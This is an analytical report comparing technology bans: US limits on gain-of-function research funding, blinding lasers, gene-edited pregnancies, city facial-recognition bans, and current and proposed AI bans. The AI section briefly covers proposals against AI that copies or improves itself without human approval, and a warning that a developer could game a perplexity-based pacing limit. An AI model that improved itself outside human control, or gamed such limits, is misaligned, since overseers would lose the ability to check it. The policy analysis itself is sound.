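Enforcement starts with the scientist who leads a project. Before applying for federal money, the scientist must decide whether the work could be dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and attest to the answer in writing. If it could be, the scientist and a committee at the institution must analyse the risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest.

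An official at the institution then certifies that the application is accurate and truthful. The funding agency checks the attestation and looks for risks the applicant missed. If it is considering a potentially dangerous project, it asks for a full risk assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous, and sends both to the review body. The body should normally give its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 for an urgent project, but the agency makes the final decision.

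The review body may also audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations, the forms in which scientists report no dangerous research, each year. This is an improvement on the 2017 framework, whose reviewers depended on referrals. If the auditors picked a quarter of the forms at random, a scientist who filed three false ones would have about a 58 percent chance (1 − 0.75³) of having at least one selected. An auditor would still have to notice that it was false. And 25 percent is a maximum, so the body could comply by auditing few forms or none.

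The duty to check continues after funding begins. If work meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop immediately and inform the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. EcoHealth Alliance had a similar duty to stop and report in 2016, but the new policy sets a deadline and specifies the penalty for missing it.

Violators can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. An agency may treat a scientist's violation as the institution's own, which could put a whole university's biology funding at risk. The penalties also cover failing to recognise an unexpected danger, so an honest mistake could trigger them.

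Agencies must also write into each award that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay. This wording refers to the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its losses from someone who knowingly lies to obtain federal money. Private citizens can bring such cases on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers, so a laboratory worker who knows an attestation is false could have a financial reason to report it.

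The published terms of the 2014 pause had no penalties. The new policy would also avoid the argument over whether the Wuhan experiments involved "SARS viruses", because it does not rely on a list of viruses and it bars all federal funding for life sciences research in countries of concern.

### Private money and computer models

The policy controls federal money, so it cannot stop a company that doesn't take any. According to its first footnote, ending all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would require a new law ("additional statutory action"). For now, the government only encourages privately funded laboratories to adopt similar reviews and warns that refusing could affect their chances of federal funding later, which gives a company that never plans to apply little reason to comply.

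The Congressional Research Service explains that, apart from the programme for listed pathogens, no general federal law on laboratory safety carries enforceable penalties. A Senate bill, the Risky Research Review Act, would create a board to review proposals for federal funding of high-risk research. This would give the review a stronger legal basis but would not extend it to private laboratories.

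Universities that take federal life sciences money must also check all their life sciences research against the definitions, including work they pay for themselves. Every year, they must report any dangerous or potentially dangerous projects to their main federal funder. Under these rules, Boston University would have had to report its 2022 chimera experiment if it met either definition. But the policy only "strongly encourages" universities to stop dangerous research that has no federal funding. The government may also treat the reports as confidential business information, which would make them less useful to the public.

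Purely computational research is generally allowed too, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. A federally funded scientist may use software to design a new form of a pathogen, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make it. This line is practical because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone, and the same software may help to design vaccines. But the scientist could publish the design, and someone with private funding could make the pathogen.

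The policy partly recognises this danger by listing hazardous information among the possible harms to society, and it leaves the problem to a White House group that will monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The 2025 order had also called for better screening of synthetic DNA purchases, including those that involve no federal money. Screening could catch some designs when a person tries to turn them into a physical organism.

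### Too loose or too strict?

Marc Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who had criticised the 2017 framework, has long wanted tighter control of this research. He cautiously supported the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, where he then worked. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* welcomed some measures but warned that the order threatened research needed to prepare for pandemics.

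The 2026 policy did not resolve Lipsitch's doubts. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the possible ways of implementing it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The policy's wording supports him, since a lenient official could decide that almost no experiment threatens society on the scale of the policy's examples and approve nearly everything, while a strict one could argue that any flu virus might cause a pandemic if it changed enough. The section on safety plans is also confusing. It requires a plan before an agency can fund potentially dangerous research, but then states that the plan is not a way to allow such research.

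Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told Reardon that she thought the policy was "intended to put a chill" on infectious disease research in general. The text doesn't establish that intention, but the policy's incentives do discourage research. A scientist who wrongly decides that an experiment is safe could lose five years of funding and endanger colleagues' grants, while one who drops the idea faces no penalty. Some scientists will presumably drop useful experiments that the review body would have approved.

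The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects that the policy's broad categories could hold back work on outbreaks and treatments. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. In a letter about the 2025 suspensions, ASM had argued that the affected research already received close scrutiny. ASM's members depend on grants for this research. Better facilities would reduce the risk of an accident but not remove it, and they would not stop someone from misusing published results.

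The government replies that the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products or defences against biological weapons. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, argues that it will prevent the most dangerous experiments while NIH continues to support science that protects public health. That may be true if reviewers apply the definitions narrowly. But the 2025 suspensions give researchers reason to worry, because NIH's leaders overruled staff who had tried to apply definitions narrowly.

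### Have the paused projects resumed?

The policy required agencies to set up the review body by 18 October 2026 and publish guidance for research institutions by 17 November. The suspension lasts until both are in place. On 28 July, NIH confirmed that projects it had flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused in the meantime.

It is unclear whether the agencies met either deadline. As of 5 December 2026, there seem to be no public reports that the guidance has appeared or that a paused project has resumed, though a laboratory could have restarted unnoticed. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 in another, and the longer period would move the deadline to 16 January 2027.

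If the suspension were lifted, projects that still count as potentially dangerous would have to go through the new review before restarting, which could take another three months. Some of the tuberculosis researchers have already waited more than 16 months. Brooke's grant was terminated rather than paused, so he may have to apply again. He told The Daily Illini in January that he did not know how to pay for the experiments his doctoral students needed to finish their degrees, and that he would have to start letting people go by the summer.

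### Could the research move abroad?

A scientist who cannot get US money for an experiment could seek funding from a foreign government or company. The US policy would not prevent this, although it bars federal funding for work in countries of concern and restricts it in countries with weak oversight. Nobody appears to have measured whether researchers or projects have moved since 2025.

GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) gives some idea of the rules outside the US, comparing the public guidance of ten G20 members with ten main components of US laboratory safety and security. Nine had guidance comparable to at least one component, but the extent of the match varied widely. For especially dangerous pathogens such as Ebola, the guidance in Australia, Canada and China matched most of the extra US precautions that GAO identified.

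A project that moved to Australia or Canada would therefore probably face familiar laboratory safety rules, at least on paper. But GAO did not examine how well any country enforces its rules, and even good safety rules do not ban making a virus more transmissible. Written guidance can settle little, since China was among the closest matches and the US order still names it as a country where Washington will not fund this research.

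The comparison also matters for projects that keep their US funding. The 2026 policy requires foreign laboratories to meet American safety standards and leaves each funding agency to judge whether they do. If agencies rely on each country's written rules, they may find many countries inadequate and end collaborations that were safe in practice. Those laboratories could then continue the work with other funding, and the United States would lose the oversight that came with its grants.

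## Which features separate the bans that held from those that were evaded?

The bans on blinding lasers and gene-edited pregnancies have held better than the city bans on facial recognition, mainly because the people they bind had less to gain from breaking them and fewer places to get help doing so. The limits on funding pathogen research fall in between, because they stopped most of the federal money they targeted but did not restrict other funding. Clear wording, easy detection and tough penalties can all help, but none of them matches how well the four measures held.

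For pathogen research, the table covers both the 2014 pause and the wider ban that began in 2025.

| | Police facial recognition | Blinding lasers | Heritable genome editing | Gain-of-function funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | City departments, mainly the police | About 110 states | Clinics and researchers in some 75 countries | Federal agencies and the researchers they fund |
| Forbidden act | Obtaining or using the software or its results | Using lasers designed to blind permanently in war, or transferring them | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Paying for experiments likely to make certain pathogens more dangerous |
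| Visibility of a violation | Low for one search, higher for an installed system | High for repeated use in battle, low for a secret transfer | Low for one birth, high for a clinic seeking customers | High in a grant application, lower once work is under way |
| Substitutes | Weak when police have only a photograph | Strong: ordinary weapons and dazzlers | Strong for most couples: embryo screening | Partial: methods without live virus |
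| Who loses by abstaining | Detectives and victims of unsolved crimes | Armies, slightly | A few couples, and companies hoping to sell the service | Researchers, and perhaps patients |
| Penalty | Mostly lawsuits; no officer known to have been punished | None in the protocol | Prison in some countries | Lost funding; since July 2026, exclusion for up to five years |
| How the rule ends | Usually by a council vote | No end date | Most laws have no end date; the US clause needs yearly renewal | 2014 pause: when a new policy was ready. 2026 ban: no end date |
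| Compliance | Good for in-house systems, poor for some requested searches | No proven violation | One known experiment, three births | Good, with a dispute over Wuhan |
| Circumvention | Other agencies and private cameras | None proven | Companies have looked abroad; no births known that way | Other funding; narrow readings of the rule |
| Durability | Most city bans remain; several state rules weakened | In force since 1998 | Stronger since 2018 | Pause lasted 38 months; broader ban since 2025 |

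### Design, tool, outcome or step

The bans differ in how clearly they define what they forbid, and one might expect the clearest to hold best. The laser protocol defines the forbidden weapon by its design, so a violation depends on what the makers intended. San Francisco banned a tool and had to amend the rule within months because new phones contained it. The pathogen rules depend on an outcome that officials must predict before the experiment. The genome-editing rules forbid placing an edited embryo in a womb, and anyone who does this can have little doubt that they have done it, although some disagreement remains about what counts as editing, notably over mitochondrial donation.

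But clarity does not predict which bans held. The laser protocol's wording was loose enough for Army lawyers to argue that it covered only mass blinding, yet no party is known to have broken it. Austin's resolution plainly covered the results of other agencies' searches, and the city's detectives used them anyway. Loose wording seems to be fairly harmless until somebody wants to do something the ban only just covers. It did the most damage in the Wuhan case, where EcoHealth Alliance had a grant at stake and a reason to argue that SARS-like viruses were not SARS viruses.

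### Getting someone else to do it

Covering intermediaries should make a ban harder to evade, but it did not determine which bans held. San Francisco and Austin both forbade using facial recognition results obtained from others. The laser protocol forbids transfers, and the 2014 pause applied to federal money even after a New York nonprofit had passed it on to a laboratory in China. The US budget clause on embryo editing, however, has little force once a company leaves the country. Yet the facial recognition bans were evaded, and the embryo rule held.

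The opposite happened, probably because help was easier to find for a face search than for embryo editing. An Austin detective needed only a colleague in Leander with a Clearview account. A couple who wanted an edited embryo would need a clinic able to make one, and no clinic is known to offer the service. John Zhang's trip to Mexico for a mitochondrial procedure shows that people can get around the American rule by going abroad once a technique exists. The rule does have a gap, but so far few techniques have been available to exploit it.

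Comparing cities supports this explanation because the technology is the same in each. San Francisco's officers had to request each search and are known to have done so only a few times, while a private network sent matches to New Orleans officers without being asked. The comparison is imperfect because New Orleans had also relaxed its ban for violent crimes. Still, a rule that covers intermediaries seems to work only if few intermediaries are willing to help or if there is a way to detect their use.

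### Acting before the technology is in use

Outside suppliers exist mostly because a technology is already in use, which suggests that bans should come early. The four cases fit this fairly well. Governments restricted blinding lasers when armies had little more than prototypes, and most restricted edited pregnancies before anyone had attempted one. Cities banned facial recognition after many police agencies had tried it. The 2014 pause came after the disputed flu experiments, but while few laboratories were doing such work.

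The history of weapons law gives the hypothesis some support. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, surveyed attempts to restrict weapons from poison to nuclear bombs and found that states accept bans more readily on weapons they have not yet fielded. States resist bans on widely fielded weapons for a long time, though not always permanently. Campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions began around 1970 and eventually produced treaties banning both, but the United States, Russia and China did not join them.

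San Francisco's police are a partial exception, since they shut down a face search system they already had. A more serious problem is that early agreement can be easy because nobody yet knows what they are giving up. In 1899, states at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons or by similar new methods. They renewed it in 1907, when aeroplanes were already flying, but Watts notes that France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify the renewal. Although the ban came early, it did not significantly restrain bombing in the wars that followed, because aircraft turned out to be too useful.

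### Substitutes, and who gives something up

The availability of a substitute fits the outcomes of the four bans better than any other feature. Armies could shoot people instead of blinding them, and most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos screened. But a detective with a clear photograph and no name often has nothing comparable to a face search. Flu researchers had a partial substitute in methods that identify promising mutations without a live virus, and their ban had a middling result.

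Watts similarly thinks that a weapon's effectiveness may be the most important factor, especially whether it can reach targets that other weapons cannot. Incendiary weapons can reach soldiers in bunkers and trenches, and states have agreed only to limit their use near civilians, despite the terrible burns they cause. Blinding lasers seemed to reach nobody that a rifle could not, so states lost little by giving them up.

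He Jiankui's experiment fits this pattern less well. His patients already had a good substitute in sperm washing, but he wanted to be the first to edit a baby, and no substitute could give him that. A substitute therefore has to satisfy the person tempted to break the rule, who may not be the person the technology is supposed to help.

Some evidence suggests that people also forgo technologies of enormous value. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, from the research group AI Impacts, defines a resisted temptation as a case where someone could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The laser ban hardly meets that definition, because there was so little temptation to resist.

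AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes three cases with larger potential benefits. Cooling the planet by geoengineering might bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet opposition has blocked even small experiments. Many countries have banned nuclear power or made it far more expensive. In 2020 drug companies did not deliberately infect volunteers to test covid vaccines, although such trials might have saved more than a month and many thousands of lives.

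It is unclear who was tempted in these cases, which makes them much weaker evidence against the idea that bans hold only when they forbid something of little value. A company that cooled the climate, for example, could not charge everyone who benefited. AI Impacts calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. The value that matters is the value to whoever would have to break the rule. A face search may be worth little to society as a whole, but it gives the detective who runs it a name.

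### Can anyone see a violation?

The visibility of violations is a poor guide to which bans held. The birth of a gene-edited baby or a secret transfer of laser weapons would be hard to detect, yet the bans on both have held. Police officers asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them, even though those searches left emails and logs. But the records for the two bans that look strongest are among the least reliable, because violations would be easy to hide.

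Which act a ban forbids also matters. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no system of verification. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that there has been no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in the 50 years since. But the Soviet Union, a party to the treaty, secretly ran a large weapons programme, whose laboratories were easier to hide than an attack would have been. The laser protocol avoids the problem of detecting secret development because it restricts only use and transfer. If it had also banned research, its record might look worse.

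### Penalties and permission

Penalties are not necessary for a ban to hold. The laser protocol has none, and the published terms of the 2014 pause had none for laboratories that carried on. Until July 2026, Japan relied on guidelines to prevent pregnancies with edited embryos, and it had no known violation. China had guidelines too, but He Jiankui broke them. Nobody is known to have repeated his experiment since he went to prison, but that can't be attributed to the prison sentence alone, because he also lost his job and his reputation.

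A more useful distinction is between rules that punish people afterwards and rules that make them get approval first. A researcher who needs a federal grant has to describe the experiment to the funding agency, and an American company that wants to test a medical product on patients has to apply to the FDA. In both cases officials can stop the work by withholding funding or permission, without having to catch anyone. But a police officer who gets around a facial recognition ban by emailing a photograph to a friend in another department doesn't need anyone's approval.

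The people who give permission also tend to be cautious. AI Impacts observes that regulators take the blame when something they approve goes wrong, get little credit when it goes well, and aren't held to account for refusing something good. It gives this as one reason ethics boards so rarely allow trials that infect volunteers. NIH officials who suspended tuberculosis studies that reviewers had considered safe were under similar pressure. The caution that makes a ban hold can therefore also extend it to work it was never meant to stop.

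Requiring permission doesn't stop researchers who can avoid the review or forge the approval. Boston University said it had paid for its chimera experiment itself, which would have put the work outside the federal review. He Jiankui's team forged the ethics approval he needed.

### When the rule runs out

Whether a ban lasts depends on which side has to win a vote to get its way, rather than on whether the ban has an expiry date. Some cases do suggest that expiry dates make bans less durable. California's temporary moratorium on face-scanning body cameras lapsed, while the laser protocol and the city bans, which have no end date, mostly survive. But Congress has renewed the US clause on embryo editing every year for more than a decade.

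A rule that ends only when a condition is met won't lapse by default, but someone has to meet the condition. In both the 2014 pause and the 2025 suspension, officials finished the new policy much later than planned, and the delay hurt the researchers.

### Does the profession disapprove?

Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves before any government acted. In January 2012, flu researchers paused their disputed H5N1 experiments for about a year. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes an earlier case. In 1971, Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, told a summer course about her plan to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, one of the instructors, was alarmed and telephoned her supervisor, and she gave up the plan.

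He Jiankui's colleagues also disapproved, but they kept quiet. A professional norm needs someone willing to speak up even when it is awkward, and it works best on people who care what their colleagues think. He Jiankui did care, but he expected admiration. Among the police, professional loyalty worked against the ban. Austin officers recommended the man in Leander to one another because detectives respect people who help them solve cases.

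Such norms can also change quickly. According to AI Impacts, scientists avoided publishing on geoengineering until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers grew more than twentyfold. A small community with a few prominent members is easy to organise, but the influence of those members also means that a few of them can undo the restraint.

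### Why the laser ban is a poor template

Watts lists three further traits that affect how easily a weapon can be restricted. States more readily ban weapons that cause injuries doctors cannot treat, such as those that blind people or leave fragments that X-rays miss. They rarely manage to ban weapons that threaten the existing military order. The medieval church failed to stop the crossbow, which let common soldiers kill armoured knights, and Britain's navy had good reason to want submarines banned but never got an effective ban. Notoriety can overcome some of the resistance to a ban, as it did when campaigners turned landmines from ordinary equipment into a scandal.

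The point about untreatable wounds may apply beyond weapons. Blindness, an inherited genetic error and a pandemic are all hard to reverse, while a wrongful arrest, however serious, usually ends. That could partly explain why facial recognition has drawn weaker rules.

A weakness of Watts's account, which he only partly acknowledges, is that it is easy to call a weapon ineffective once states have given it up. He says that chemical weapons never seemed to offer enough military advantage, but armies bought them in huge quantities, presumably because they thought the weapons were worth the money. He does concede that politics, timing and personalities can outweigh any trait of the weapon. William Perry's change of mind in 1995 is a good example.

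The laser ban was an unusually favourable case even by these standards, because campaigners could describe one injury that everybody understands and fears, caused by one recognisable kind of device. Autonomous weapons cause no distinctive wound, and autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, often without changing how it looks. *Autonomous weapons* (Watts 2016) finds that they have some traits that make weapons easier to regulate and others that make them harder to regulate, and concludes that states are unlikely to accept a specific treaty soon. A rule requiring human control over every attack would remove the need to define a forbidden class of weapon, but it would not solve the inspection problem that Crootof raised.

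Developers sometimes hold back without a ban, for other reasons. Maas, a legal scholar who studies abandoned technologies, mentions three in his Verfassungsblog essay: a long and uncertain path to a working product with no profitable uses along the way, control by a single strong institution, and public aversion. Control by one institution helps explain the 2014 pause, because NIH paid for so much of the relevant research. The first reason may not hold back embryo editing, because companies that develop CRISPR treatments for existing patients are improving the same tools. The technique may therefore become reliable without anybody investing in edited babies.

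### Recombinant DNA and human cloning

The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA, which means joining genetic material from different organisms, is a useful check because it depended almost entirely on scientists' restraint. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, who had been Mertz's supervisor, asked colleagues everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Many scientists protested, but Berg and Singer write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that the pause was "universally observed", and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* agrees. Berg and Singer are not neutral, since they organised the conference at Asilomar, California, that ended the pause in February 1975, but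 no breach seems to have come to light. The field was small, few laboratories could do the work, and the pause delayed them by only a few months. NIH then issued strict guidelines, which it relaxed as the feared dangers failed to appear. The guidelines bound only institutions with NIH funding, though Imperiale and Casadevall report that private companies followed them voluntarily. Restraint was harder when waiting could mean losing to a rival, and the first well-known breach came in early 1977, when laboratories were racing to clone the insulin gene. A researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had approved but not yet certified. He had apparently misunderstood the rule, but by Yi's account the team kept working with the results for a time after discovering the mistake, and only later destroyed them.

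Bans on human reproductive cloning are a weaker check because they resemble the genome-editing moratorium so closely. After the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, dozens of countries prohibited using the same method to make a baby, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning. The United States has no federal law that makes reproductive cloning a crime. No cloned child is known to exist. At least one group wanted to break the norm. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement, announced a cloned baby in December 2002 but never produced any evidence. As with embryo editing, few people need the technique, most of them have alternatives, and it is unreliable. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Primates can be cloned, however, as Chinese scientists showed when they announced the birth of two cloned monkeys in 2018. The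 absence of cloned children suggests that low demand and strong disapproval can prevent a practice for decades, even where there is no criminal penalty. It does not show how the bans would fare if many people wanted a clone.

### Four cases and too many explanations

The table lists eight features that could explain why a ban held. Each is either present or absent, so they can combine in 256 ways, and four cases can show at most four of those combinations. The features also occur together. The laser and embryo bans both came early, covered technologies with good substitutes, and required little of most of the people they applied to, so comparing them with facial recognition cannot show which of these features mattered most.

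A larger sample would help, but it is not ready. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed or abandoned, and says many need much more analysis. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists human genetic engineering and various weapons as plausible examples that the group has not investigated. Even a finished list would miss technologies that people quietly dropped early on.

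The most informative cases would be those with either an early start or a good substitute, but not both. The 1899 balloon declaration came early but restricted something with no good substitute, and it failed. Chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, were already in refrigerators and spray cans all over the world when governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them, but manufacturers could develop replacements, and countries have since phased out nearly all production. These cases suggest that a good substitute matters more than an early start, but there are only two of them, and trade restrictions and funding for poorer countries also supported the chlorofluorocarbon treaty.

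## Which AI capabilities are already banned, and which bans are proposed?

Almost every AI ban in force forbids a use of AI or the sale of a product, but still lets developers build systems with the underlying capability. The European Union has the best-known list of such bans, and on 2 December 2026 it added one that comes closer to restricting a capability. Many scientists, campaigners and employees of AI companies want governments to be able to stop or slow the building of superintelligence, or of AI that improves itself without human direction. No government appears to have passed a law that stops or slows either.

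### Banning a use and banning a capability

A ban on a use applies when someone uses a system in a prohibited way. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, but people there can still use the same chatbots for other things. US regulators decided in 2024 that robocallers need a person's consent before using an AI-generated voice, but the voice software stayed legal.

A ban on a capability applies earlier than a ban on use. It applies when a developer builds a system that can do the forbidden thing, even if nobody uses it that way. An inspector would need a capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do a specific thing, to check compliance. Use bans are easier to write for general-purpose AI, because a model that finds software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker.

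Laws aimed at the most capable models mostly impose duties instead of bans. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't forbid them to build anything.

### What Article 5 forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It began with eight prohibited practices:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that distort their behaviour and cause significant harm
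- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty with the same effect
- scoring people on their social behaviour or character and treating them unfairly as a result
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- building face databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the web or security cameras
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
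- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation
- identifying people live in public places for law enforcement, with some exceptions

Most of these bans apply to particular uses of a technology. Software that reads emotions from a voice is legal in itself. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a call centre may use it on customers but not to track employees' emotions. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as well as most research and testing before a product reaches the market.

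The rule on live identification restricts only use, so police may buy the software, which San Francisco's ban would not allow. Police may scan a public place to find missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Their country must first pass a law permitting this, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If they don't get it, they must stop and delete the results.

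Officers therefore need permission first. But Article 5 does not cover searches of stored images, the kind the detectives in San Francisco and Austin wanted. The Act allows those searches under milder rules.

Companies that break Article 5 risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators have had this power since August 2025, but no such fine seems to have become public. Companies may be complying, or national authorities may have done little to look for violations.

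The case of Clearview AI, whose software Leander's police used for their Austin colleagues, suggests that fines alone may not be enough. The Dutch privacy regulator fined the company €30.5 million in 2024 for building its face database, after French, Italian and Greek regulators had each fined it €20 million. All four regulators relied on privacy law that predates Article 5. In response to the Dutch fine, Clearview said that it had no place of business in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable.

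Another part of the Act covers general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and it requires the developer to assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission could in effect use these powers to ban individual models, although the Act names no forbidden capability. In October, ten weeks after the powers began, Euronews published *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

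### The ban on nudification apps

The EU's newest ban covers AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that members approved the ban in June, as part of a package that otherwise simplified the law. The ban took effect on 2 December.

The EU AI Act now prohibits selling, supplying or using a system that "generates or manipulates" realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent (quoted in Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban can apply to a general image generator as well as to an app that advertises undressing people, because it isn't limited to systems designed to produce such material. The laser protocol, by contrast, covers only weapons "specifically designed" to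 blind.

Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. This requirement makes the nudification ban the closest of the Article 5 bans to a capability ban, because a developer has to change the product before anybody misuses it. But the underlying model may still be able to draw naked bodies, as long as the provider blocks unlawful requests. It is unclear how the rule will work for models that people download and run themselves, since users can often remove the safeguards. The ban is only three days old, so there is no useful evidence on compliance yet.

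### Red lines and superintelligence

In September 2025, as world leaders gathered at the United Nations, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It was organised by the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The signatories urged governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, but left governments to choose the lines. The organisers' examples include both uses, such as mass surveillance and AI control of nuclear weapons, and capabilities, such as AI that can copy itself without human approval. As of December 2026, there is no sign of an agreement.

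The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Under the proposal, the ban would stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

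These conditions are close to those that scientists set for heritable genome editing in 2015, and they have the same weakness, since nobody is responsible for deciding when they are met. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, proposed a date instead of conditions. Its July proposal would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries.

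### AI that improves itself

Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio and Hinton, agreed on an early version of this ban in Beijing in March 2024. They wrote that no AI system "should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The words "be able to" make this a ban on a capability, whether or not anybody uses it.

More recent proposals focus on the pace of AI development. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They asked for a way to slow everyone down together rather than a ban, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. According to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Anthropic endorsed the statement and its chief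 executive, Dario Amodei, signed it.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on self-improvement and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit comes closest to banning a specific capability. Amodei wants to prevent models from building their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He doesn't object to AI companies using AI to speed up calculations on their chips or to write code for filtering data, as they have for years.

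Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. This would restrict only the use of a finished model, but he also wants the government to be able to block a model's training if it presents an unacceptable risk, which would amount to a ban on building it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits for AI developers based partly on perplexity, a score for how poorly a model predicts text. A lower score usually means a more capable model. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, like the idea but think other limits would work better. They warn that a company could manipulate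 the score, for example by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was.

### Nuclear weapons, Congress and the Manchester Compact

The proposal with the most powerful backers is also the narrowest. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This restricts only one use of AI, so both armies may still build systems that analyse warnings of an attack or recommend a response. The statement isn't a treaty and provides for no inspections. Neither government had said that it wanted a machine to make the decision, so they probably gave up little by agreeing.

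Members of the US Congress had already tried to write a similar rule into law. A 2023 bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have denied federal money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass. In December 2024 Congress adopted a weaker statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

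The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is much broader. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to join a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, and fine those who refuse at least $1 million a day. The programme would test for dangers such as loss of human control. The bill sets a condition on release rather than banning a capability, though it would also have the department recommend permanent rules. Like the facial recognition bill, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

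The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international agreement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced on 30 November that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would have four parts:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
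- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham described AI that builds itself without human control as a "dangerous tipping point", but none of the compact's four parts forbids building it. The compact could still lead to a ban if governments decided that people cannot step in once AI directs its own development. Burnham warned that waiting for the G20 summit in November 2027 would be too slow, as Reuters reported in *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

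### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei announced that Anthropic had already postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also try a 14-day version of the waiting period.

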